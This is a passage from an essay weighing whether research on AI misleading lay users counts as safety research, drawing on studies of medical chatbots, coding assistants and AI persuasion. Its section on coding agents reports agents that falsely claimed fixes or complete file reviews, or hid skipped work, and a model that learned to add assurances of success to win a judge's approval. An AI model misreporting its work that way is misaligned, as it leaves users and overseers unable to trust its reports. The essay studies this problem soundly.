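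The same experiment tested two remedies, a tentative tone and disclaimers. The tentative tone changed little, because participants rated the chatbot as confident whichever tone it used. Disclaimers made people slightly more willing to seek a second opinion, but the effect varied widely between scenarios. These results give little support for relying on "please consult a professional" to protect users.

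In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential for harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them. Ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 can't represent the public, but their ratings are consistent with non-experts judging medical answers mostly by how the answers sound.

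*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than those of human clinicians, even when the AI was demonstrably wrong. The patients were also less inclined to challenge the AI's advice.

These experiments are better evidence than the Oxford experiment that chatbots can mislead users, because the researchers knew which answers were false. They don't measure how often a chatbot would give those answers in ordinary use.

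### Doctors as users

Studies that Bean and colleagues review suggest that doctors also find it difficult to take a model's good advice and reject the bad, so lack of medical knowledge may not be the whole problem. In one study, radiologists with help from an AI system read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the system alone. In another, physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

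*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with 46 physicians whose work includes assessing skin conditions. Each completed 16 cases with a model's support, for a total of 736 paired decisions. The invitation didn't mention that the model's answer or its citations were wrong in some cases. The physicians became more accurate with the model, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

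Those two effects can easily occur together. The model answered about 86% of the eligible questions correctly. Suppose a physician who is right 70% of the time adopts all its answers. Her accuracy rises to 86%, but she now makes every one of the model's mistakes, including some on questions she would have got right alone. A hospital that looked at her average accuracy would consider the tool a success, even though patients with the affected conditions would have been better off if the physician had never used it.

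### Newer models

The Oxford participants used their chatbots in the autumn of 2024, and all three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said in a story published in The Star that the company had phased out the tested model and that its current models answer health questions significantly better. By OpenAI's own figures, they are also about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That would address the fault in the headache conversation if the models ask the right questions and users answer them.

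A GP who co-wrote the study replied to this objection in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. She argued that studies of triage with newer systems suggest the same problems remain, and that the failure was in communication, not medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

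Tests from 2026 give mixed results. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT written scenarios, and KIOS reports that ChatGPT treated 52% of the emergencies as less serious than they were. In one scenario, the patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and was close to respiratory failure, but ChatGPT did not advise going to the emergency department. It recognised textbook emergencies but made errors in more complicated cases, where the answer depended on how long the patient could safely wait.

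OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) supports a version of that objection, arguing that a triage test's format affects how many failures it finds.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found errors mostly in the opposite direction. Researchers sent chatbots single messages describing psychiatric problems of varying urgency. In one set of results, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 emergencies, but they were right about only 42.0%, 45.5% and 42.9% of cases overall because they tended to rate milder problems as too urgent. On this test, at least, the two newer models were barely more accurate overall than GPT-4o, which the Oxford participants used.

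In *Please don't trust your chatbot for medical advice*, Marcus cites another study that tested 21 leading models and concluded that they were still limited in early diagnostic reasoning. A patient who has just noticed a symptom is at that early stage, before anyone has collected the relevant facts.

None of these tests repeats the Oxford experiment, because researchers wrote the messages and no layperson had to interpret the replies. *SymptomAI* (2026), a study of a chatbot for everyday symptoms, identifies the same gap, saying that earlier work with laypeople who had real health needs was modest in size and relied on subjective measures, such as how helpful the chatbot seemed. The researcher-written tests make it hard to argue that newer models have solved the problem, but they can't show whether people using those models now do better or worse than people using a search engine.

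### Studies that found a benefit

Some recent studies are more encouraging, particularly when the patient is about to see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Participants used either a chatbot that had been given minimal instructions or one of two versions of an agent designed to prepare them for an appointment. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated the agents' advice as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient. They found medical safety similarly high in all groups.

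The experiment compared chatbots with each other, so it doesn't show that using one is better than using none. Patients also reported their own preparedness, and a patient can feel well prepared while holding a false belief about her illness, although she does have an appointment with someone who can correct it.

In a study published in *The Lancet*, 98 patients at a clinic in Boston talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot's suggestions included the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Physicians watched every conversation live and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*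 (2026).

That is a good result for a first clinical trial, but there could be no stops in 98 conversations even if the true rate were about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. A doctor was also reading along, so the patients weren't relying on their own judgement as the Oxford participants were.

There is some evidence that AI can help patients without a doctor's supervision. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of how patients' plans to seek care and their actual use of it changed after they used an AI symptom-assessment platform. Patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. Such platforms can work quite differently from a general chatbot, for example by asking a fixed series of questions,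 so the result may be better evidence for careful questioning than for language models.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI help tends to make communication clearer and improve patients' understanding, provided the information is accurate. Most of the included studies that checked for serious errors found none, though physicians in one study judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful.

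Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told KIOS that he encourages patients to use AI tools because care is expensive and hard to get, and the advice is "substantially better than nothing". The Oxford experiment doesn't contradict him, because its control group could use the internet and so wasn't going without help.

### Documented injuries

Experiments with invented patients can't injure anyone, so evidence of actual harm has to come from elsewhere. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following the chatbot's advice on reducing salt intake. The case shows that a person can become seriously ill after acting on a chatbot's answer, but not how often this happens or whether the same person would have found equally bad advice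 on a website.

Warnings from safety organisations don't show how often patients are harmed either. ECRI, a non-profit that works on patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. According to Science News, the examples in ECRI's report include confident wrong diagnoses, invented body parts and recommendations for dangerous products. These are faults in chatbot output, and the ranking is a judgement about risk rather than a count of injured patients.

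Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT incomplete descriptions of symptoms, and experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of its 94 responses correct. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, treats this result only as evidence that the answers could mislead people, because the study did not measure how many people received a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment as a result.

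Rare injuries would be very hard to detect in experiments as small as the current ones. If bad advice seriously harmed one in a million of the people who consult ChatGPT about their health each day, it would harm about 40 people a day. An experiment with 1,298 participants would almost certainly include none of them.

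## What happens when people rely on AI for programming

Anyone can test a program by running it, whereas a patient can't safely test a diagnosis. If a chatbot's code calls a function that doesn't exist, the program stops with an error message, so even a user who can't read code learns that something is wrong. But running a program doesn't reveal every fault. The program can do everything the user asked and still let a stranger read her database, or work on the ten files she tried and fail on the eleventh. An assistant can also report that it has finished a job when it hasn't.

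*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes a participant who asked an assistant for code to sign a message cryptographically. An error message showed that the code lacked the line that loads a library, so the participant added it, wrote some tests, saw them pass and submitted the program. The program signed messages correctly but wasn't secure, and nothing on the screen indicated that.

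### Security with and without an assistant

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people and excluded those who failed a screening question or quit, which left 47, 85% of them students. Thirty-three had an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for several short tasks in which a careless solution would be open to attack. Two raters graded each answer.

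| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, the assistant often wrote code that pasted whatever name the program's user typed into a database command. An attacker could then type a command instead of a name, and the database would run it. This vulnerability appeared in 36% of the answers written with the assistant and 7% of those written without it. The program works for ordinary names, so testing it with them won't reveal the problem.

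On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure answers trusted it more than those who wrote secure ones. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so its 21% is three people. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, its effect on individual tasks never met the stricter threshold they used because they were making several comparisons.

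In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found much less harm. They gave students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half of the students, chosen at random, received suggestions from a weaker version of Codex as they typed. These students produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above that of the others. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code that students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the assistant introduces no new security risks, but a limit of 10% doesn't rule out a small increase. Only 58 of the 105 students who signed up wrote code that the researchers could analyse, so the two groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

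The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their C task. Their assistant often answered in JavaScript when people wanted C, and nobody copied its C code directly. Some of the C answers that counted as secure solved an easier problem or didn't work at all. In the Python and JavaScript tasks, security depended on something the request didn't spell out, such as which library is safe, and the assistant supplied working code that ignored it. In C, much of the danger comes from mishandling memory, which programmers easily do without help, so the assistant probably added less risk. Model strength doesn't explain the difference in any simple way, because the experiment that found more harm used the stronger model.

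Neither experiment tested people who can't program. Perry and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a question about a simple loop, and Sandoval's students were expected to know C already. But many participants weren't security experts. In Perry's database task, people without security experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's outputs, while those with some copied 6.7%. Codex is now several generations old, so these figures don't measure how often a current model writes insecure code.

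### People who build software without reading the code

The surgeon who can't read her own program is more like the participants in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). The first ten worked in marketing, sales or business development, used data in their jobs, and had no professional experience in programming or data science. The model Llama 3.1 ran eight analyses of sales data for an imaginary television company, and participants read a plain-language account of each one without seeing the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three people who were best at finding them earned a bonus.

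Participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. For example, one task was to calculate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI tried only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed. Most also missed that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales ignored holidays, even though seasonal selling is part of their trade.

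Virk and Liu then tested whether a clearer layout would help another 18 people. Eight of nine people who saw the explanation divided into separate steps noticed that the AI had tried only one price. When each step also came with two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed, possibly because the technical detail overwhelmed them. But on four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to show which layout is better.

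These participants had an advantage over real users because the researchers had checked that every explanation matched the code. The surgeon's assistant, by contrast, might describe her program without mentioning that it drops patients. Some of the flaws were poor choices of method rather than false statements, so a participant who missed one didn't necessarily believe something untrue.

Vibe coders, who build whole programs by describing them to an AI, generally know that the code may be faulty. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who work this way. The groups gave similar answers about the quality of the code, and all three recognised that it can look right but have deeper problems.

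Non-developers were more likely than the other two groups to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. They were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the fault. Only non-developers reported never checking code before using it, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked. About one in six non-developers used vibe coding for production work in their job.

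Practice seems to explain much of this. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had used the tools and how much they coded with and without AI, a person's group no longer predicted how they checked their code. People who coded more without AI checked more often. But the survey relied on self-reports, and someone who always checks may still miss errors.

Debugging can go badly for people who can't interpret an error. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites Chou and colleagues' analysis of livestreamed sessions, in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat without understanding them. In another study it cites, experienced developers reviewed code selectively and edited it themselves when the AI went wrong.

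Some lay builders do well, however. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how one of its authors, a professor of primary school studies, specified an app in Romanian, had Google's tool build it, tested it and dealt with its bugs without expert help. The tool made significant mistakes, but she knew what the app should do and could recognise when it didn't do it. This is a single case, and she was already skilled with software. She also couldn't have learned from using the app as intended whether an attacker could misuse it.

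Few studies compare lay builders with professionals directly. *Vibe coding* (2025) examined videos of experienced programmers and cautions that non-programmers may work quite differently. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) mentions a study in which less experienced students relied more on prompts, while advanced students more often reviewed and changed the code. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, 78% of the 144 sources on this question described vibe coding as something for novices or non-programmers. The review reports no finding on how novices and experts differ, because it recorded whom each source addressed but not how the groups compared.

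### Professionals who misjudge their own speed

Being able to read code doesn't protect people from every false belief about their tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks. They worked on large software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, task by task, whether a developer could use AI tools, and calculated

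change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their time on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

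These developers had expected to save time, and weeks of experience barely changed their minds. Their belief that they were working faster did not come from a model's claim, so the tools may have left a false belief in place rather than created it. The result gives the applicant good reason not to rely on people's own reports of how much an assistant helped them, even when those people are experts.

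The slowdown was specific to its time and setting. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, estimated that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on a set task, though with a wide confidence interval. METR began a new experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

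METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore left out the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most.

It is harder to say whether developers still misjudge the effect. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much more valuable their work had become, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The survey didn't measure actual gains, so it can't show how accurate today's estimates are. The earlier trial is the only study METR knows of that measured both perceived and actual gains in the same people.

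### Agents that report on their own work

A coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself, often for a long time, and then writes a summary of what it did. Developers may not follow each step, so they rely on this summary to decide what to check. A user who can't read code has little other information about the agent's work.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with the agents' own records. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Some unsupported claims may be true, so the share of reports containing a false claim may be lower.

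In one session, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added some code and wrote that "this ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent found that its code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but its claim to have fixed the problem was false. The user discovered the mistake without reading the code, because the errors came straight back. If the fault had shown up only once a month, the user might have believed the agent's claim for weeks.

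Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users challenged and agents then conceded were wrong or unsupported. Most of them (69%) overstated success. Dealing with a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. These were only the claims that users caught, and the users were developers, who are better placed than most people to catch them.

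Experiments can measure false reports more exactly because they record the agent's actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to say what they had covered. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers then checked the logs, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

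The agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the skipped files. About 55% of all runs therefore ended in a report that could mislead someone who trusted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

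The models misreported in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed to have finished in 59% of its incomplete reviews and disclosed the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 66%. A test that counted only false statements would make Grok look far more honest, although a larger share of its incomplete reviews would leave readers with the wrong impression. The honesty benchmark MASK doesn't measure this problem of selective truth.

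These rates come from long reviewing tasks, so they don't show how often agents misreport shorter jobs. Another language model classified the reports. Because no people read them and Yang's sample consisted of developers, it's unclear how often someone without programming training would believe a false report.

AI developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents that describe how a model was tested and how it behaves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic reports measurements of "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 can pass on claims from the helper agents it delegates work to without verifying them.

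Training could encourage such reports if it rewards confident statements of success. Similarly, rewarding programs for passing two easy tests produced convincing but faulty code. Yang and colleagues mention a simulator, Qwen-AgentWorld, that learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. An AI judge gave these predictions higher scores, but they became no more accurate.

### What lay users can check

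Someone who can't judge a program or a diagnosis directly may still be able to test it. The available checks differ between the two fields:

| Check | Programming | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Try the answer | Usually quick and safe on a copy of the data | Can be dangerous, and the result may take days |
| Use an example with a known answer | Possible if the user can work one out by hand | Rarely possible for her own illness |
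| Undo a mistake | Often possible with a backup | Sometimes impossible |
| Compare the answer with what she already knows | Works if she knows what the program should do | Works for her own symptoms, if she knows which ones matter |

The checks that make programming look safer in this comparison work only for faults that the user thinks to look for. The surgeon could invent ten patients, calculate the infection rate by hand and compare it with the program's answer, but she would discover the missing patients only if at least one invented patient had no follow-up date. To find a security hole, she would have to imagine what an attacker might type. And if an agent reports that it has reviewed 60 files, she can't learn from running the program whether the agent opened them all.

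Designers can do some of this checking for her. An agent leaves a record of its actions, so a separate program could display a list of the files the agent never opened next to its summary. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage this way, without relying on a model's judgement. Checking a claim such as "the problem is fixed" takes more interpretation. Yang and colleagues built a detector for such claims that compares a report with the record of the work. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. Simply asking the same model to look for unfaithful claims scored about 13 points lower.

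Fawzy and colleagues recommend that tools point out likely errors, explain how to evaluate the code and state their uncertainty. Explanations may not be enough, because Virk and Liu's participants had accurate ones and still missed obvious flaws. A check that needs no technical knowledge would probably help more. The surgeon's assistant could report that her spreadsheet contains 240 patients but her results include only 212, and she would know to ask about the other 28.

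A medical chatbot has no comparable record to check, because often only the patient knows the missing facts. Its designers can make it ask when a headache began, which GPT-4o failed to do in the Oxford experiment, but the patient's answer won't confirm the diagnosis. So while a coding tool can often run another test, the chatbot needs to send a patient with a dangerous symptom to someone who can examine them.

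## The arguments for and against inclusion

People who accept the evidence from medicine and programming can still disagree about whether the applicant's project is safety research, because they may have different views of what the field is for and what its money would achieve.

### The size of present harm

One argument for including her project starts from the people whom AI systems already mislead:

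1. AI safety research exists to prevent serious harm from AI systems.
2. AI systems seriously harm many people by misleading them.
3. A harm is no less serious because it reaches someone through a false belief.
4. Research on preventing that harm is therefore AI safety research.

A funder who defines safety as preventing catastrophe will reject the first premise. Most of the other definitions allow it, so the argument depends on the second premise, which is harder to defend than it looks. Doctors have reported individual injuries, such as a bromide poisoning, but nobody has counted them. In the Oxford experiment, people using chatbots were worse at naming a relevant condition than people using their usual sources, but about as good at choosing what to do. Many people could therefore act on bad chatbot advice and be no worse off than if they had used a search engine.

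Even a funder who accepts the whole argument might spend the money on something else. Suppose, as before, that bad advice seriously harms one in a million of the people who ask ChatGPT about their health each day, or about 14,600 people a year. Suppose also a 1% chance over the next decade of an AI catastrophe that seriously harms 10 million people, which averages out at 10,000 a year. On these invented figures, the two problems are about the same size. Catastrophe becomes about seven times larger if its chance is 10%, or if bad advice harms only one person in ten million. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to rank the problems, and a funder would also need to know how much a grant could reduce each one.

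### Lay users as stand-ins for supervisors

Another argument should interest people who care only about catastrophe, because it works even if the harm to today's users is small:

1. People will have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check.
2. A lay user with a chatbot is already in that position, and experts can still tell when the chatbot has misled her.
3. The things that mislead lay users, and the things that protect them, will also apply to supervisors.
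4. Studying lay users now is therefore a way to prepare for supervising more capable systems.

Sandwiching experiments rely on the same reasoning. The reasoning is weakest at its third premise, because a misled customer differs from a misled supervisor in several ways.

Studying how chatbots mislead users helps with future systems only if both mislead people for the same reason. If a chatbot misleads patients because its training rewarded convincing answers, a later system trained on its supervisors' approval could well mislead them for that reason too. The people who rate answers for RLHF are already supervisors, and Wen and colleagues found that such raters approved more of a model's wrong answers after it had been trained this way. But a future system might mislead its supervisors in pursuit of some goal of its own. Studies of flattery and honest mistakes would then be a poor guide to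 its behavior, especially if it could tell when someone was testing it.

Users and supervisors also have to fail in the same way for evidence about users to apply to supervision. A supervisor is looking for errors and may have logs, automatic tests and other AI systems to help. If patients believe false answers only because they skim, that is weak evidence about an auditor whose job is to read carefully. It is more worrying if patients read carefully and still can't tell which claims are false.

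Finally, the protection has to work when no expert is available. Telling a patient to see a doctor helps only while the doctor knows more than the chatbot. The surgeon's patient count needs no expert. A supervisor could use a similar check on a much more capable system, as long as the system couldn't tamper with the numbers.

The applicant could make her study more useful for this purpose by telling some volunteers that the chatbot makes mistakes and paying them to find the mistakes. If those volunteers did no better than the rest, inattention would be a less likely explanation for the false beliefs.

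### Whether the problem grows with capability

This preparation would be of little use if more capable models misled people less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

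The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions of practising against the AI and studying their old conversations, after which the AI still led by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21p out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers.

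The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

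Participants could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). For supervisors, this is the most important result, although nobody had asked the participants to look for errors.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and that one built to debate couldn't match professionals. AI has therefore become more persuasive over the same years that models became more capable. But that comparison spans different studies, and the main results don't show persuasiveness rising steadily from weaker models to stronger ones. A fast, mediocre model might also produce many claims.

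Persuading someone is also different from misleading them. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, the topics were policies on which informed people disagree, and some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did. The experiments show that current models could sway a supervisor who judges them by what they say, but not that the models would try to without instructions, or that the next generation will be worse.

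When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is somewhat reassuring for voters, but it wouldn't help a supervisor who has to decide the same afternoon whether to approve a system.

An AI company could limit how much a system writes to its auditors. In the experiment, such a limit made the AI about as persuasive as a skilled human. The company would have less reason to impose the same limit on a product, because participants enjoyed talking to the slower, briefer AI less and felt they had learned less from it.

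### What tests without people miss

The last argument for inclusion concerns methods:

1. A safety test should detect the harm it is supposed to prevent.
2. Whether a user ends up with a false belief depends on the user as well as the model.
3. A test that scores only the model's output can't show what the user believes.
4. Safety research therefore needs studies with people.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, made an early version of this case in *Science*. They called the field's technical agenda inadequate. Only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI, according to *AI safety on whose terms?*

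They were stating a position, but later work provides evidence for it. In the Oxford experiment, neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real users would do. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from explainable AI, a field that tries to show users how a model reached its answer. Researchers there developed technical methods assuming that explanations help people work with AI. Others tested this on people and found that explanations can make users rely on the model too much and make worse decisions.

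Tests without human participants also have trouble measuring models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, a common score for social bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

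The usual objection is that studies with people cost too much and take too long. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that a planned experiment on how people interact with AI would have cost $300,000, while another put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 a paper. The company may also replace the model before a study is finished. These are good reasons to use such studies sparingly, perhaps to find out which cheap tests predict harm, but they don't make a cheap test valid if nobody has compared its results with what happens to people.

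The argument has a more important limit, which is that it supports a method and leaves the subject open. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, agree that safety research needs experiments with people, but they want to study misuse. They ask how much more harm a malicious person can do with a model than with existing tools, and call the difference "harmful capability uplift". They recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their main measure is

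U = performance of people with the AI ÷ performance of people alone

If people do a dangerous task five times as well with the AI as without it, U is 5. If they can do the task only with the AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. Researchers can't have volunteers make real weapons, so they must use safe substitute tasks and show that performance on these predicts performance on the dangerous ones.

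The applicant could use almost the same design. In the earlier example, 38 of 100 chatbot users and 24 of 100 search users ended with the wrong answer, so false beliefs were about 1.6 times as common among chatbot users. She could use the real task rather than a substitute, since asking about a painkiller is safe if she corrects the volunteers before they leave. Vaccaro and colleagues also want experiments large enough to detect a worrying effect 95% of the time, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. By that standard, detecting a real rise from 24% to 38% would take roughly 280 volunteers in each group.

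A funder could accept everything Vaccaro and colleagues say about method and still reject her proposal, because their experiments deal with threats posed by users, while hers deal with harm to users.

### Companies' own reasons to fix errors

People who would leave her project out of safety research can argue from the market:

1. Customers dislike wrong answers and will pay for better ones.
2. AI companies therefore already spend heavily on reducing errors.
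3. Safety money is scarce and should go to problems that nobody else will pay to solve.
4. Safety research should therefore leave misled users to the companies.

The first premise holds for errors that customers notice, but not for sycophancy, which participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A company that relied on user satisfaction would get little warning of either problem.

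Companies have other reasons to act. A hospital can test a chatbot before buying it, an injured patient can sue, and journalists can embarrass a company, so some misleading behaviour will get fixed without safety grants. But in each case someone outside the company has to discover the problem, which is what the applicant is offering to do. Companies' priorities can also shift. Lazar and Nelson wrote in 2023 that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

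The argument also concerns who should fund the research, which is a separate question from whether it counts as safety research. Airlines have strong commercial reasons to prevent crashes, but people still call that work aviation safety.

### A word that covers every fault

Some critics worry about the label itself:

1. The word "safety" is useful only if it separates some problems from others.
2. Almost any fault in an AI system can mislead or harm somebody.
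3. If misled users count as a safety problem, almost every fault will count.
4. The word would then no longer tell funders or readers anything.

Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund, who called the mixing of terms absurd. He contrasted existential risk with the question of whether an image generator shows enough Muslim women in headscarves when asked for a car mechanic. He thought the confusion benefited people who wanted to promote diversity.

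His example is about representation, though, and few people would put an unrepresentative picture in the same class as a wrong drug dose. Safety research can include the dose without having to include the picture. An airline's safety department can handle loose seat bolts as well as engine fires because it ranks problems by severity and frequency.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary distinctions. This principle is fair but can be hard to apply. A funder that invites proposals on every harm may have to compare a study of patients with a mathematical proof about drones, and may not have reviewers who understand both. It can therefore reasonably restrict a grant program to one kind of problem without claiming that the others fall outside AI safety.

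### Safety work that mostly raises capability

The most technical argument for exclusion is also the one with the most data behind it:

1. A model that makes fewer errors misleads fewer users.
2. Developers already reduce errors by making models more capable in general.
3. More capable models bring new dangers, such as helping people to make weapons.
4. Research on misled users would therefore mostly pay for capability in the name of safety.

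People who accept this argument want safety funding to produce "differential progress", which improves safety more than it improves AI in general. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, makes this a condition of support in *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about a funding programme. NSF's call similarly restricts projects that improve safety mainly by raising ordinary performance.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how much safety benchmarks differ from capability tests. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety advances. A company might do this for publicity, or a researcher to win a grant. It can also happen without these motives, because people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety.

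To get a single measure of capability, Ren and colleagues first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, because a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Each model's capability score is its total on that combination.

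They next compared the order in which the capability score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

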